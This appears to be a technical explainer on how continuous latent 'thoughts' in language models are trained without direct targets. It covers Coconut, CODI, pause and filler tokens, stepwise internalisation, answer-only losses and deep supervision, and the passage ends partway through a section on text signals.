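# How continuous thoughts are trained when no one knows what they should contain

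## What is a continuous thought, and why is there no correct value to train it toward?

A continuous thought is a vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, that a language model computes while working on a problem and then uses as its next input, in place of a word it would otherwise have written. The main purpose is to make step-by-step reasoning shorter and faster. Continuous thoughts are hard to train. A model learns to reason in writing by imitating written examples, but there are no such examples for continuous thoughts because no one knows what a good one would contain.

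### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small 2019 model that many researchers in this area still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given some text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

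Inside the model everything is numbers. The model first looks up an *embedding* for each token, a vector of fixed length: 768 numbers in GPT-2, 2,048 in the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, mixing in information from earlier positions. The vector that leaves the last layer at a given position is the *last hidden state*. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, a survey, describe a text as tracing a path through this space of vectors, which the model projects back onto the vocabulary to predict each next token. In notation close to that of Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*,

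$$h_t = F\big(e(x_1),\dots,e(x_t)\big), \qquad p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t).$$

Here $e$ looks up an embedding, $F$ stands for all the layers, $W$ is a matrix that turns the hidden state into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes out as tokens before its answer. Suppose three boxes hold 12 pens each, and the owner gives 5 pens away and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. To find how much money comes in, the model could write 3×12=36, 36−5=31, 31×2=62. Writing these steps helps because the model doesn't have to do all three operations in a single pass through its layers. It makes another full pass for each new token, and every later pass can use the numbers already written.

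### The feedback loop

Writing out the reasoning is slow, though, and many of the tokens in an ordinary chain are there for grammar and flow. It also limits how much information each step can pass on. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 16 bits, while the hidden state behind it has 768 components. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into formal upper bounds, and caution that a vector's extra capacity can just as easily fill with noise.

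Continuous thoughts skip the choice of token. The model processes the question, and its last hidden state goes straight back in as though it were the embedding of the next word. The model runs again, produces another hidden state, takes that one in too, and so on for $K$ steps:

$$z_k = \mathrm{proj}\Big(F\big(e(x_1),\dots,e(x_T),\, z_1,\dots,z_{k-1}\big)\Big), \qquad k = 1,\dots,K.$$

The $x$'s are the tokens of the question and $z_k$ is the $k$-th continuous thought. After $K$ steps the model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer $a$ token by token, with probability $p(a \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_K)$. The function proj is an optional small network. Hao and colleagues leave it out of their method, Coconut, and feed the hidden state back unchanged. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses two layers followed by a normalisation, and removing it lowered accuracy by about one percentage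 point.

Special tokens mark the start and end of the continuous thoughts. Researchers usually fix the number of thoughts, $K$, in advance. Hao and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide when to stop, but a constant number worked about as well, so they used that. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, their GPT-2 model took 0.26 seconds per grade-school maths problem with a written chain of thought and 0.09 seconds with continuous thoughts.

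The wider term *latent state* covers any internal vector that stands in for part of a written chain, whether or not it is fed back as the next input. For the pens problem, suppose there is one latent state per written step, so that $K=3$. (Coconut and CODI both use six states on problems of this sort, but three are easier to follow.) The second state, $z_2$, then replaces 36−5=31, but only in the sense that it takes that step's place in the sequence. The training determines whether it holds 31, the subtraction, or anything to do with pens at all.

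### Two training problems

With a written chain $c_1,\dots,c_N$, the data supply one reference token at every position. After "36−5=" the reference is "31", and the loss there is $-\log p(\text{31})$, which is zero when the model is certain of 31 and grows as the probability falls. The loss for the whole chain is the sum

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{written}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(c_i \mid x, c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}).$$

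A mistake in the subtraction therefore raises the loss at that step. *SuperThoughts* (2026) calls this a dense gradient signal and identifies its absence as the key challenge for latent methods. Written chains also let the model process the whole solution in one pass and score all positions together, because the data already contain every token.

For $z_2$ the data contain nothing. Chen and colleagues write that latent states "have no observable ground truth", and their formulas show what follows. The probability of a written solution splits into one factor per token, and training can score each factor. With a latent trajectory $L$ in the middle, the probability of an answer $y$ is

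$$p(y\mid x) = \int p(y\mid L, x)\, p(L\mid x)\, dL,$$

an average over every trajectory the model might have taken. Only $y$ appears in the data, so only $y$ can be scored. Hao and colleagues accordingly switch the loss off at latent positions. They also lose the single pass: nobody can hand the model its thoughts in advance, so training has to produce them one after another, and $n$ thoughts cost $n+1$ passes.

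A researcher can't work out a single right $z_2$ for the pens problem and add it to the dataset, because different values of $z_2$ can lead to the same answer, 62. The state could hold 31. But a model could also compute 3×12×2=72 and then subtract 10, in which case $z_2$ might hold 72. Or $z_1$ could do the first two operations together and leave $z_2$ unused.

Knowing that $z_2$ should represent 31 would not determine its 768 numbers. The probability of "62" varies smoothly with $z_2$, so a small change leaves the answer the same, and a whole region of values is acceptable. The numbers also have no meaning apart from the weights that process them. Reordering the 768 coordinates in the same way throughout a model's weights leaves its text unchanged but reorders the numbers in every continuous thought, whereas the token "31" is the same label for any model that shares the vocabulary. Starting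 from one pretrained model fixes the order of the coordinates, but the weights still change during training, so a vector that works well early on may work badly later.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Thought Flow* that many trajectories may yield the same correct answer with different amounts of computation. They conclude that a method should spread probability over the good trajectories instead of searching for a single best one.

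Written reasoning is not unique either, and the 72-minus-10 route makes a good written chain too. But somebody has already chosen the one solution that appears in the dataset, and the model learns to imitate it, even if the choice was arbitrary. No such choice has been made for latent states, so the researcher has to make it by picking a loss, which affects what the vectors end up containing.

Researchers disagree about how much of a handicap it is to have no correct value to train toward. Hao and colleagues see some advantage, since a model with no words to copy might find a better representation of a reasoning step than language offers. Shen and colleagues attribute their model's reduced memorisation of its training set to the lack of exact targets to imitate. Chen and colleagues stress the risk that a model trained only to get the answer right may find a *shortcut*, a route to the answer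 that bypasses the latent states.

### Where the substitute signals come from

Researchers have tried six main sources of training signal for continuous thoughts. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) uses only the answer, while making the problems gradually harder. Coconut uses the written steps that still follow the latent ones. CODI uses the internal activations of a teacher, which is the same model, with the same weights, reading the written chain instead of the latent states. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) trains each latent state toward an average of the embeddings of the tokens it replaces. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires that a separate decoder can recover the written step from the state. Zou and colleagues use a reward for reaching a good answer in few steps.

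Worked through for the pens problem, with one latent state per written step, the six come out as follows.

| Source of the target | What training compares or scores | Does $z_2$ have a target of its own? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | The model's prediction after $z_1, z_2, z_3$, against "62" | No | *Learn Your Own Thoughts* |
| Later text | The model's predictions after $z_1, z_2$, against "31×2=62" and the answer | No, but the next written step follows it directly | Hao and colleagues |
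| A teacher's activations | Activations just before the answer, with latent states against with the written chain | No; the comparison happens at one later position | Shen and colleagues |
| Averaged embeddings | $z_2$, against the mean embedding of the tokens in "36−5=31" | Yes, a vector | Yerram and colleagues |
| Text recovered from the state | A decoder's output given $z_2$, against "36−5=31" | Yes, a piece of text | Wei and colleagues |
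| Rewards | A score that rises with answer quality and falls with the number of states | No, but stopping after $z_2$ earns a score too | Zou and colleagues |

The two rows where $z_2$ has its own target both fit the form $f(z_i) = g(r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the stretch of written reasoning that $z_i$ replaces. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) uses this form and treats the choice of $f$ and $g$ as the core design decision. For averaged embeddings, $f$ leaves its input unchanged and $g$ takes the mean. For recovered text, $f$ is the decoder and $g$ leaves its input unchanged.

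Most methods combine rows. CODI and SIM-CoT both keep a loss on the answer alongside their other terms, and so does MUX.

Researchers classify latent reasoning methods differently, as their labels for Coconut's training show. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, call Coconut weakly supervised because nothing constrains its latent states directly. Wei and colleagues call its supervision answer-level. Chen and colleagues classify the same training scheme as process supervision because it relies on written steps, and they reserve "outcome supervision" for training on the answer alone. A finding about "weakly supervised" models in one paper may therefore concern methods that another paper puts in the opposite category. Classifying methods by where the training target comes from avoids most of this confusion.

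### The data and the two reference points

The usual training set is GSM8k-Aug. Yuntian Deng and co-workers made it by prompting GPT-4 to extend GSM8k, a collection of grade-school word problems, to 385,620 training examples. The chains contain only equations, in the same form as the pens example, and average 20.3 tokens. In one problem, 30% of 600 employees got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the model must find how many got neither. Its chain is 600×30/100=180, 600×10/100=60, 180+60=240, 600−240=360. Models are tested on the 1,319 problems in the original GSM8k test set.

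ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built, tests search instead of arithmetic. Each question lists rules about invented categories, such as "Every terpus is a brimpus." The model must decide, for example, whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus by finding a path through the rules from Tom to one of them. On average, a question has 23 categories and names joined by 36 rules, and the shortest path is 3.8 steps. There are 17,886 training questions and 500 test questions, and guessing gets about half of them right. The average question has 1.6 equally short correct paths, so here too the reference chain is not always the only correct one.

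Two reference models give latent results their scale. One trains on questions and answers with no chain at all, and the other trains on written chains and writes a chain when tested. Their accuracies, in percent, are:

| Model and test | Reported by | No chain | Written chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8k | Hao and colleagues | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| GPT-2, GSM8k | Shen and colleagues | 19.1 | 44.1 |
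| GPT-2, GSM8k | Chen and colleagues | 18.7 | 43.1 |
| GPT-2, GSM8k | Wei and colleagues | 19.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8k | Shen and colleagues | 30.9 | 61.6 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | Hao and colleagues | 76.7 | 77.5 |

On GSM8k the two references lie about 25 points apart for GPT-2, which leaves room to measure. By Hao and colleagues' figures, a latent method that scores 30% has closed about half the gap. The references themselves move by one to three points between papers, however, so a one-point lead over a number from somebody else's paper means very little. (The papers are not fully independent either. Wei and colleagues' no-chain figures match Shen and colleagues' on all four of the test sets they share, so they are probably the same run.)

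On ProsQA, written chains add less than one point over having no chain, which is within the run-to-run variation that Hao and colleagues report. Their chain-writing model often invents rules that the question does not contain, or follows a valid path to the wrong category. Beating written chains on ProsQA is therefore a much weaker achievement than matching them on GSM8k.

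## What does a loss on the final answer alone teach?

Every question in these datasets comes with its answer, so the simplest way to train latent states is to score only the answer. This is the *answer-only loss*. For the pens problem it is $-\log p(62 \mid x, z_1, z_2, z_3)$. The latent states affect that probability, so training can adjust the weights that produce them. To work out the adjustments, training uses *backpropagation*, which starts from the loss and works backwards, calculating how much a small change in each number the model computed would change the loss. These rates of change make up the *gradient*.

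Researchers hope that if extra computation would help the model reach 62, the model will learn to use it during training. They tried this before anyone fed hidden states back into a language model, by giving models extra positions that contain no information.

### Pause tokens

In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal, Ji and colleagues added one meaningless token, the pause, to a model's vocabulary. During fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model to a particular task, they put 10 or 50 copies of it after each question. They applied the loss only to the answer, ignoring the model's predictions at the pauses. All the copies share one embedding, so the token added only 1,024 parameters to their one-billion-parameter model. But the layers compute another set of vectors at each pause, which can collect information from the question in a different way, and the answer can draw on all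 of them.

They also added pauses during pretraining, the long earlier phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They placed pauses at a random 10% of positions and skipped the loss wherever the next token was a pause. They then compared, on nine tasks, models trained with pauses in both phases, in one phase, or in neither.

With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter model beat the ordinary one on eight of the nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. Scores rose by up to 8 points on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and from 7.5% to 8.5% on GSM8k. With pauses only in fine-tuning, about five tasks improved, by smaller amounts, and GSM8k got worse. Pauses only in pretraining gave clear gains on two tasks, so most of the benefit came from computing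 over the pauses at test time. The one-point gain on GSM8k is weak evidence, because 50 pauses did no better than none on that test, and Goyal and colleagues report the better of 10 and 50 pauses for each task, a choice that the ordinary model doesn't have.

Goyal and colleagues conjecture that pretraining matters so much because ordinary pretraining biases a model toward being "quick", and fine-tuning doesn't undo this. The amount of training signal may also play a part. They pretrained on 200 billion tokens, about 20 billion of which were pauses, and the loss on each real word after those pauses could shape what the pauses computed. Fine-tuning provides only one short answer per question to learn from.

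Pauses also add the wrong kind of computation for a problem like the pens, where each step needs the result of the one before. The model processes all the pauses in parallel through the same stack of layers, so they add no sequential depth. Goyal and colleagues point out that a written chain of $M$ tokens in a model with $L$ layers allows roughly $M \cdot L$ operations one after another. Continuous thoughts share that advantage because each one starts a new pass, so six of them add 72 layers of sequential depth to the 12-layer GPT-2.

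### Filler tokens

Two off-the-shelf models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, scored the same on common question-answering and maths tests whether or not a row of meaningless dots came before the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) investigates whether such models can't use the dots for useful computation or just haven't learned to.

Pfau and colleagues built a task to suit dots, called 3SUM. The input is a list of digit strings, such as A=05, B=75, C=22 and D=13. The model must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here B, C and D do, because 7+2+1=10 and 5+2+3=10. The team trained a small four-layer model from scratch on ten million such problems. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, a model that answered at once got 66%, which they call near-random, despite five times as many passes through the data. A model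 with dots before the answer got 100%.

That 100% depended on mixing two kinds of training examples. Half had dots, and half had a written chain that listed the sum of every pair of strings. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, so that the answer was the only informative target, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than answering at once. The mixed training shows that the network could solve the task over dots, but it failed to learn how from the answer loss alone.

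The pair sums helped because each depends only on the question. The model can compute B+C without knowing A+B, so each dot can compute a different sum in the same layer. In the next layer, each dot can check for a third string that cancels its sum, and the last position can check whether any dot found one. The written chains give each position its own training target for this procedure, and presumably the same weights then carry it out where the text shows only a dot.

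Training on more natural written chains did not transfer to dots. In these chains, the model lists a triple only if its first digits sum to zero and then checks the remaining digits, so each entry depends on results written earlier, which dots don't record. Eight of nine runs trained this way failed to use the dots. The ninth scored above 95%, but it still reached 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it was barely using them.

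Pfau and colleagues also checked that the successful models were computing something over the dots. They froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and retrained that layer with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots, reaching 98% when the layer had access to 60% of them. However, adding dots cannot enable a standard language model to solve problems that aren't highly parallel, and finding out whether two points in a graph are connected is thought to be one of these.

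Larger models have since improved at this. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that frontier-scale models do multi-step reasoning over dots and counting sequences, and that the intermediate values can be decoded from their hidden states. So the ability can arise in large models after general training, but this doesn't show whether a loss on one task's answers can produce it.

### Latent states trained on the answer alone

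Continuous thoughts have the depth that pauses and dots lack, so they are a fairer test of the answer-only loss. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 with six continuous thoughts on GSM8k-Aug for 25 passes through the data, applying the loss only to the answer tokens. All their models started from a GPT-2 that had already learned to write full chains over 11 passes, so it had already been trained on the arithmetic.

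The latent states added nothing. The model with them got 18.3%, about the same as the no-chain model and far below the one that writes a chain. A second variant got only 9.8%. Repeating the comparison on a larger model and on ProntoQA, a test of multi-step logical deduction, gave much the same picture:

| Test | No chain | Latent states, answer-only loss | Written chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8k | 18.7 | 18.3 | 43.1 |
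| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8k | 33.0 | 33.8 | 60.2 |
| ProntoQA | 78.6 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

The written chain helps very little on ProntoQA, but there was room to improve, since latent states trained with the help of written steps reached 97.4% on the same test.

Chen and colleagues also added the six new states a few at a time, which may be easier to learn than all six at once. They still used no written steps. Accuracy rose from 13.0% in the first stage to 18.7% in the fifth, then fell to 18.2%, the same as the no-chain score.

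Shen and colleagues report a slightly more favourable result. When they removed the term that matches CODI's latent states to the teacher, GPT-2 still got 24.5% on GSM8k, about five points above their no-chain model. But that version was still trained to write chains alongside the latent task, so it learned from far more than the answer. Shen and colleagues conclude that the model treated writing chains and using latent states as two independent tasks.

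### Gradient norm and drift

To find out why training failed, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the loss depends on each latent state. For the state at position $k$ they computed

$$G_k = \left\lVert \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dz_k} \right\rVert_2 .$$

The gradient with respect to $z_k$ is a vector of 768 numbers, one for each component of the state, and $G_k$ is the magnitude of that vector. A large $G_k$ means that a small change in the state could change the loss a lot. A value near zero means that a small change would barely affect the loss, so training does little to alter the state.

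They found that the gradient was concentrated on $z_1$ and weak at the other five positions. The loss on held-out problems fell early in training, levelled off and then rose. They interpreted this as a shortcut in which the model relies on the earliest states and never learns to spread its computation over the later ones. That is plausible, but held-out loss also falls and then rises in ordinary overfitting.

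Chen and colleagues also plotted the path of the average latent state in two dimensions after each training pass, with the embeddings of the written chains as a fixed reference. The states moved steadily away from the reference region, a movement they call *manifold drift*. Drift alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a good latent state need not resemble a word embedding and a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of a 768-dimensional state. Better evidence comes from a separate decoder that they trained to recover the written steps from frozen latent states. On ProntoQA its loss was 0.546 for answer-only states and 0.434 for states trained with written steps, so the answer-only states held less of the written reasoning in a form the decoder could use.

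### Why the first state gets the strongest signal

Shen and colleagues list as a limitation of CODI that the gradient for the first of six thoughts, $z_1$, has to travel back six or more steps, which could make training difficult. If the gradient fades with distance, $z_1$ should get the least of it, but Chen and colleagues found that it gets the most.

The disagreement disappears once one counts the routes from a state to the answer. A language model keeps every earlier position available, so the answer can attend directly to $z_1$ just as it can to $z_6$. Each state also feeds into all the later ones. The full gradient adds up both kinds of influence:

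$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dz_k} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} + \sum_{j>k} \left(\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial z_k}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dz_j}.$$

The term $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial z_k$ is the direct influence of $z_k$ on the answer, and the sum is its influence through later states. With three states, as in the pens problem, $z_1$ can affect the answer directly, through $z_2$, through $z_3$, or through $z_2$ and then $z_3$. These are four routes, while $z_2$ has two and $z_3$ has one. With six states, the first has 32 routes and the last has one.

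A toy calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose each of six states is a single number with a direct effect $d$ on the loss, and a change in any state changes every later state by $r$ times as much. Then state $k$ gets a signal of $G_k = d(1+r)^{6-k}$. With $r=0.3$, the first state gets about 3.7 times the signal of the last. In an old-fashioned recurrent network, where only the last state reaches the output, the signal would be $d\,r^{6-k}$, and the first state would get about 0.2% of the signal of the last. Shen and colleagues' worry applies to the recurrent network, or equivalently to the single longest route through a model like CODI.

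Real gradients are vectors that can cancel, so having more routes doesn't guarantee a larger total. The toy formula also predicts an even slope from $z_1$ to $z_6$, while Chen and colleagues saw a peak at $z_1$ and little after it. The rest of this mismatch probably depends on which states the model learned to use. If the answer draws mainly on the question and on $z_1$, which comes straight from the question, the later states have little direct effect and receive little gradient, so training barely changes how the answer uses them. In that case, the weak gradients are partly a result of the model ignoring the later states and partly a reason it keeps ignoring them, and measuring gradients can't separate the two. Corrupting the states and checking whether the answer changes is a more direct test of whether the model uses them.

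A narrower version of Shen and colleagues' concern also still holds. To solve the pens problem step by step in its latent states, the model would have to store 36 in $z_1$ and use it to compute 31 in $z_2$. The gradient that would teach $z_1$ this role reaches it only through $z_2$ and $z_3$. Early in training, those states do nothing useful yet, so this gradient carries almost no information about what $z_1$ should contribute to them. The strong gradient at $z_1$ comes mostly from the direct route, which rewards whatever immediately makes "62" more likely.

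### What the loss requires of $z_2$

A loss on the final answer alone doesn't teach the model to store any particular value in $z_2$. The gradient pushes $z_2$ in a direction that makes 62 more probable, but that direction depends on how the current weights use $z_2$, and it need not lead toward 31. A model that does both multiplications first and stores 72 in $z_2$ has just as low a loss. If the model already gives 62 a probability close to one by some other route, the gradient is close to zero and $z_2$ can hold anything.

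A loss on the final answer also gives little information about where a mistake happened. Suppose $z_2$ did hold a subtraction but came out as 30, and the model then answered 60. A written chain would show the error at the subtraction. The answer-only loss measures only the error in the final answer, which should have been 62, and training on it changes every weight that contributed, including the ones that computed 3×12 correctly.

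GPT-2 gets nearly a fifth of GSM8k right by going straight from the question to the answer, with no chain and no latent states. Improving at this is easier for the model because it lowers the loss immediately, whereas building a three-step calculation in vectors helps only when all three steps work and the answer uses the result. Similarly, Pfau and colleagues' model gained nothing from learning one pair sum while the rest of the procedure was missing.

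### An answer loss after every segment

One remedy is to apply the same loss more often. Deep image classifiers had a similar problem, in which the gradient became too small before it reached the early layers. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) proposes adding a small classifier with its own loss right after the layer where the average gradient drops below $10^{-7}$, a technique still called *deep supervision*.

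Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, applied the idea to latent reasoning. Their model, HRM, has 27 million parameters and two small networks, one of which updates its state more often than the other. A short run of these updates forms a *segment*. After each segment the model produces a complete answer, and training compares it with the correct one and updates the weights. The next segment starts from the state that the last one left behind. *Random Recursive Models* (2026), which uses the same scheme, writes the handover as

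$$h_0^{(j)} = \mathrm{sg}\big(h_T^{(j-1)}\big),$$

where $h_T^{(j-1)}$ is the state at the end of segment $j-1$ and sg is a *stop-gradient*: training treats the state as a fixed input and doesn't work back through the segment that produced it. Each loss therefore trains only its own segment.

This suits a network in which only the latest state reaches the output. With one loss at the end, the gradient for an early segment would have to pass back through all the later ones, and it would fade as in the toy calculation. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes the problem as having one label for an arbitrary number of segments. It adds that backpropagating every loss through the whole history would make the computation grow with the square of the number of segments. With the stop-gradient, the computation grows in proportion to the number of segments.

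The method did well on grid puzzles. Wang and colleagues trained HRM on about 1,000 examples per task, with no pretraining and no written chains of thought. They report nearly perfect accuracy on hard Sudokus and on finding the best path through 30×30 mazes. On ARC-AGI-1, where a model sees a few example pairs of coloured grids and must apply the same transformation to a new grid, they report 40.3% for HRM and 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model released in early 2025.

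*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports lower figures for HRM, 55% on Sudoku and 75% on mazes. Its simpler Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses one two-layer network with at most 7 million parameters, reached 87% on Sudoku and 85% on mazes. TRM also got 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Much of this performance seems to come from the repeated losses. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, analyzed HRM and found, as Jolicoeur-Martineau reports, that adding them raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 from 19% to 39%. The recursion inside each segment raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%. *Random Recursive Models*, from October 2026, also finds that repeated losses seem to be a main source of performance on both Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1. Jolicoeur-Martineau's own experiments show that how far back the gradient goes within a segment matters too. HRM passes it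 back through only the last two of six network evaluations. TRM got 56.5% on Sudoku with a similar shortcut and 87.4% when she let the gradient flow through a full round of updates.

HRM also repeats the loss fewer times during training than its limit of 16 segments per puzzle suggests. It learns when to stop early, and on the Sudoku dataset it averaged fewer than two segments. At test time it uses all 16.

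Repeated losses also change what the state holds. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that one of HRM's two states is the model's current answer in vector form. In a Sudoku example, she could decode that state into a proposed grid, but the other state did not correspond to a solution. This is expected with an answer loss after every segment, because the state that produces the output must contain a draft of the answer each time.

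A draft answer is useful in a Sudoku because correct digits in a half-finished grid make the next ones easier to find. Even without repetition, the answer loss gives feedback on each of the 81 cells, and a 30×30 maze has 900 cells. The answer to the pens problem is a single number. A repeated loss would train $z_2$ to give 62 immediately, and a state halfway to 62 has no obvious use for the next step. Wang and colleagues and Jolicoeur-Martineau tested grids, not word problems, so their results don't show that repetition would make answer-only training work on GSM8k. Hao and colleagues moved the loss closer to $z_2$ in a different way, by leaving 31×2=62 in the text for the model to predict.

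## Can predicting the remaining written steps replace the missing target?

Before Coconut, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models without latent states on partly deleted chains. Their method, *stepwise internalisation*, starts with a model that writes full chains. Training then deletes the chain a few tokens at a time, beginning with the first, until the model goes straight from the question to the answer.

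### Deleting the chain from the front

Once the first $s$ tokens of the chain have gone, the loss covers whatever remains:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\log p(c_{s+1},\dots,c_N,\, a \mid x).$$

In the pens problem, deleting the first "3" makes the task barely harder, because the model only has to start its text at "×12=36". Once "3×12=" is deleted, the model must write 36 immediately after the question, so it has to do the multiplication inside its layers. Later it must write 31 immediately, which takes two operations, and finally 62.

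Deng and colleagues deleted tokens at a steady rate, eight per pass through the data when they trained on 7-digit multiplication. Each deletion changes the loss abruptly, which destabilises AdamW, the usual *optimiser* (the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates). AdamW sets the size of each update from running averages of a weight's past gradients and squared gradients, and after a deletion those averages come from a loss that no longer applies. So they reset the optimiser at every deletion by clearing the averages. About 2% of the time they also deleted extra tokens at random, to give the model some practice at the next stage before it began.

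Accuracy on 7-digit multiplication was lower with each of four changes: removing the resets, removing the random extra deletions, deleting 16 tokens per pass, and deleting from the end of the chain instead of the beginning. Deleting from the end probably did worse because only the text after a gap provides a training signal about the missing steps. A model can predict the text before the gap without knowing what the gap contained. Deleting from the beginning leaves as much text after the gap as possible.

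GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, learned to multiply 9-digit numbers with 99% accuracy this way, while the same model trained without chains got only 29% on 4-digit numbers. The gains on GSM8k were smaller. GPT-2 Small reached 30%, compared with 13% with no chain and 41% with a written one. Mistral 7B, a larger model, reached 51%, compared with 38% with no chain and 68% with a written one. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, improved only from 28% to 31%, although it got 74% when it wrote out its chains.

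All the computation still has to fit into the forward passes that produce the answer. GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to multiply 11-digit numbers without writing any steps. When it internalized only some of the steps, it was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as when it wrote them all.

### Putting thoughts in the gap

Coconut fills the gap with continuous thoughts, so the model gets extra passes through its layers to make up for the steps it no longer writes. At stage $k$, Hao and colleagues replace the first $k$ written steps with thoughts and train on the text that is left. With one thought per step and written steps $s_1,\dots,s_J$, the loss is

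$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\sum_{j=k+1}^{J} \log p(s_j \mid x, z_{1:k}, s_{k+1},\dots,s_{j-1}) \;-\; \log p(a \mid x, z_{1:k}, s_{k+1},\dots,s_J),$$

where $z_{1:k}$ stands for the first $k$ thoughts. The pens problem goes through these stages:

| Stage | Latent states | Deleted text | Text that still supplies a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 3×12=36, 36−5=31, 31×2=62, then the answer 62 |
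| 1 | $z_1$ | 3×12=36 | 36−5=31, 31×2=62, then 62 |
| 2 | $z_1, z_2$ | 3×12=36, 36−5=31 | 31×2=62, then 62 |
| 3 | $z_1, z_2, z_3$ | the whole chain | 62 |

On GSM8k, Hao and colleagues used two thoughts per step and three stages after the initial one, for a total of six thoughts. Some chains have more than three steps, so they added a last stage that deletes any remaining written steps without adding thoughts. On ProsQA, they used one thought per step and six stages, because its longest chains have six steps.

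At stage 3, the pens problem is again trained with a loss on the answer alone. Chen and colleagues found that this loss gave no improvement over having no latent states. The earlier stages can help only by changing the weights the model has when stage 3 begins.

### What a state must do to lower the loss

Under Hao and colleagues' objective, a thought lowers the loss only by making the later text easier to predict. They point out that this does not encourage the thought to compress the step it replaced.

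The pens problem doesn't show this difference, because each step starts with the result of the one before. To write "31×2=62" at stage 2, the model needs 31, the result of the deleted step. After it writes 31, the rest is easy to predict, because the 2 is in the question and 62 follows from the visible text. Nearly all the signal about the deleted steps therefore comes from predicting 31.

In the problem about 600 employees, the chain was 600×30/100=180, 600×10/100=60, 180+60=240, 600−240=360. Stage 1 removes the first step, but the model doesn't need 180 to write the second, so the signal for 180 comes from the third step, "180+60". At stage 2 the model needs both 180 and 60 to write that sum. At stage 3 it needs only 240, and the loss no longer encourages it to keep 180 and 60 separate. The states therefore have to supply different information at each stage, and they never have to record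 the deleted text.

The question also stays visible throughout. The model computes its thoughts from the question and never sees the deleted steps, so a thought can't add information to the question. It can only save the model computation later. If GPT-2 can compute 30% of 600 in its 12 layers when it needs to write 180, the loss is just as low with an empty $z_1$.

Some trained models do seem to rely mainly on the question. Cui and colleagues added random noise, far larger than the latent states, to the latent input just before the answer. The accuracy of GPT-2 trained with Coconut fell from 34.1% to 3.8% on GSM8k, but only from 97.8% to 89.0% on ProsQA. With the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, GSM8k accuracy fell from 37.0% to 20.6%, which is still more than half its original level.

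### How much the thoughts add

Hao and colleagues tested versions of Coconut with one part removed, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the stages from the effect of the thoughts. All of these are GPT-2 results, in percent:

| Training | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Thoughts without stages, answer-only loss | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Stages with nothing in the gap | 21.6 | 95.5 |
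| Stages with pause tokens in the gap | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Stages with continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Stepwise internalisation | 30.0 | 98.2 |
| Written chain | 42.9 | 77.5 |

On ProsQA, the stages account for nearly all the gain. A model with no thoughts scores within two points of Coconut, so the ProsQA score is weak evidence that continuous thoughts search several paths in parallel. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on that test.

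The thoughts matter more on GSM8k, where they add 12.5 points over an empty gap and 10 points over pause tokens, which lack the extra sequential depth. However, stepwise internalisation gets within about four points of Coconut without any thoughts. Hao and colleagues suggest that its token-by-token deletion may make training easier. They took its score from Deng and colleagues instead of rerunning the method, and the reference models in that paper score slightly lower (13% and 41%) than Hao and colleagues' own. The benefit from continuous thoughts could therefore be anywhere from a few points to about twelve, depending on how well the researcher designs the deletion schedule. Hao and colleagues left combining the two methods to future work.

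### The text signal and the optimiser

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8k-Aug with one thought per written step, then removed parts of the procedure. The full staged version reached 31.2% accuracy. Staged training without written steps reached at most 18.7%, so predicting the remaining steps added 12.5 points.

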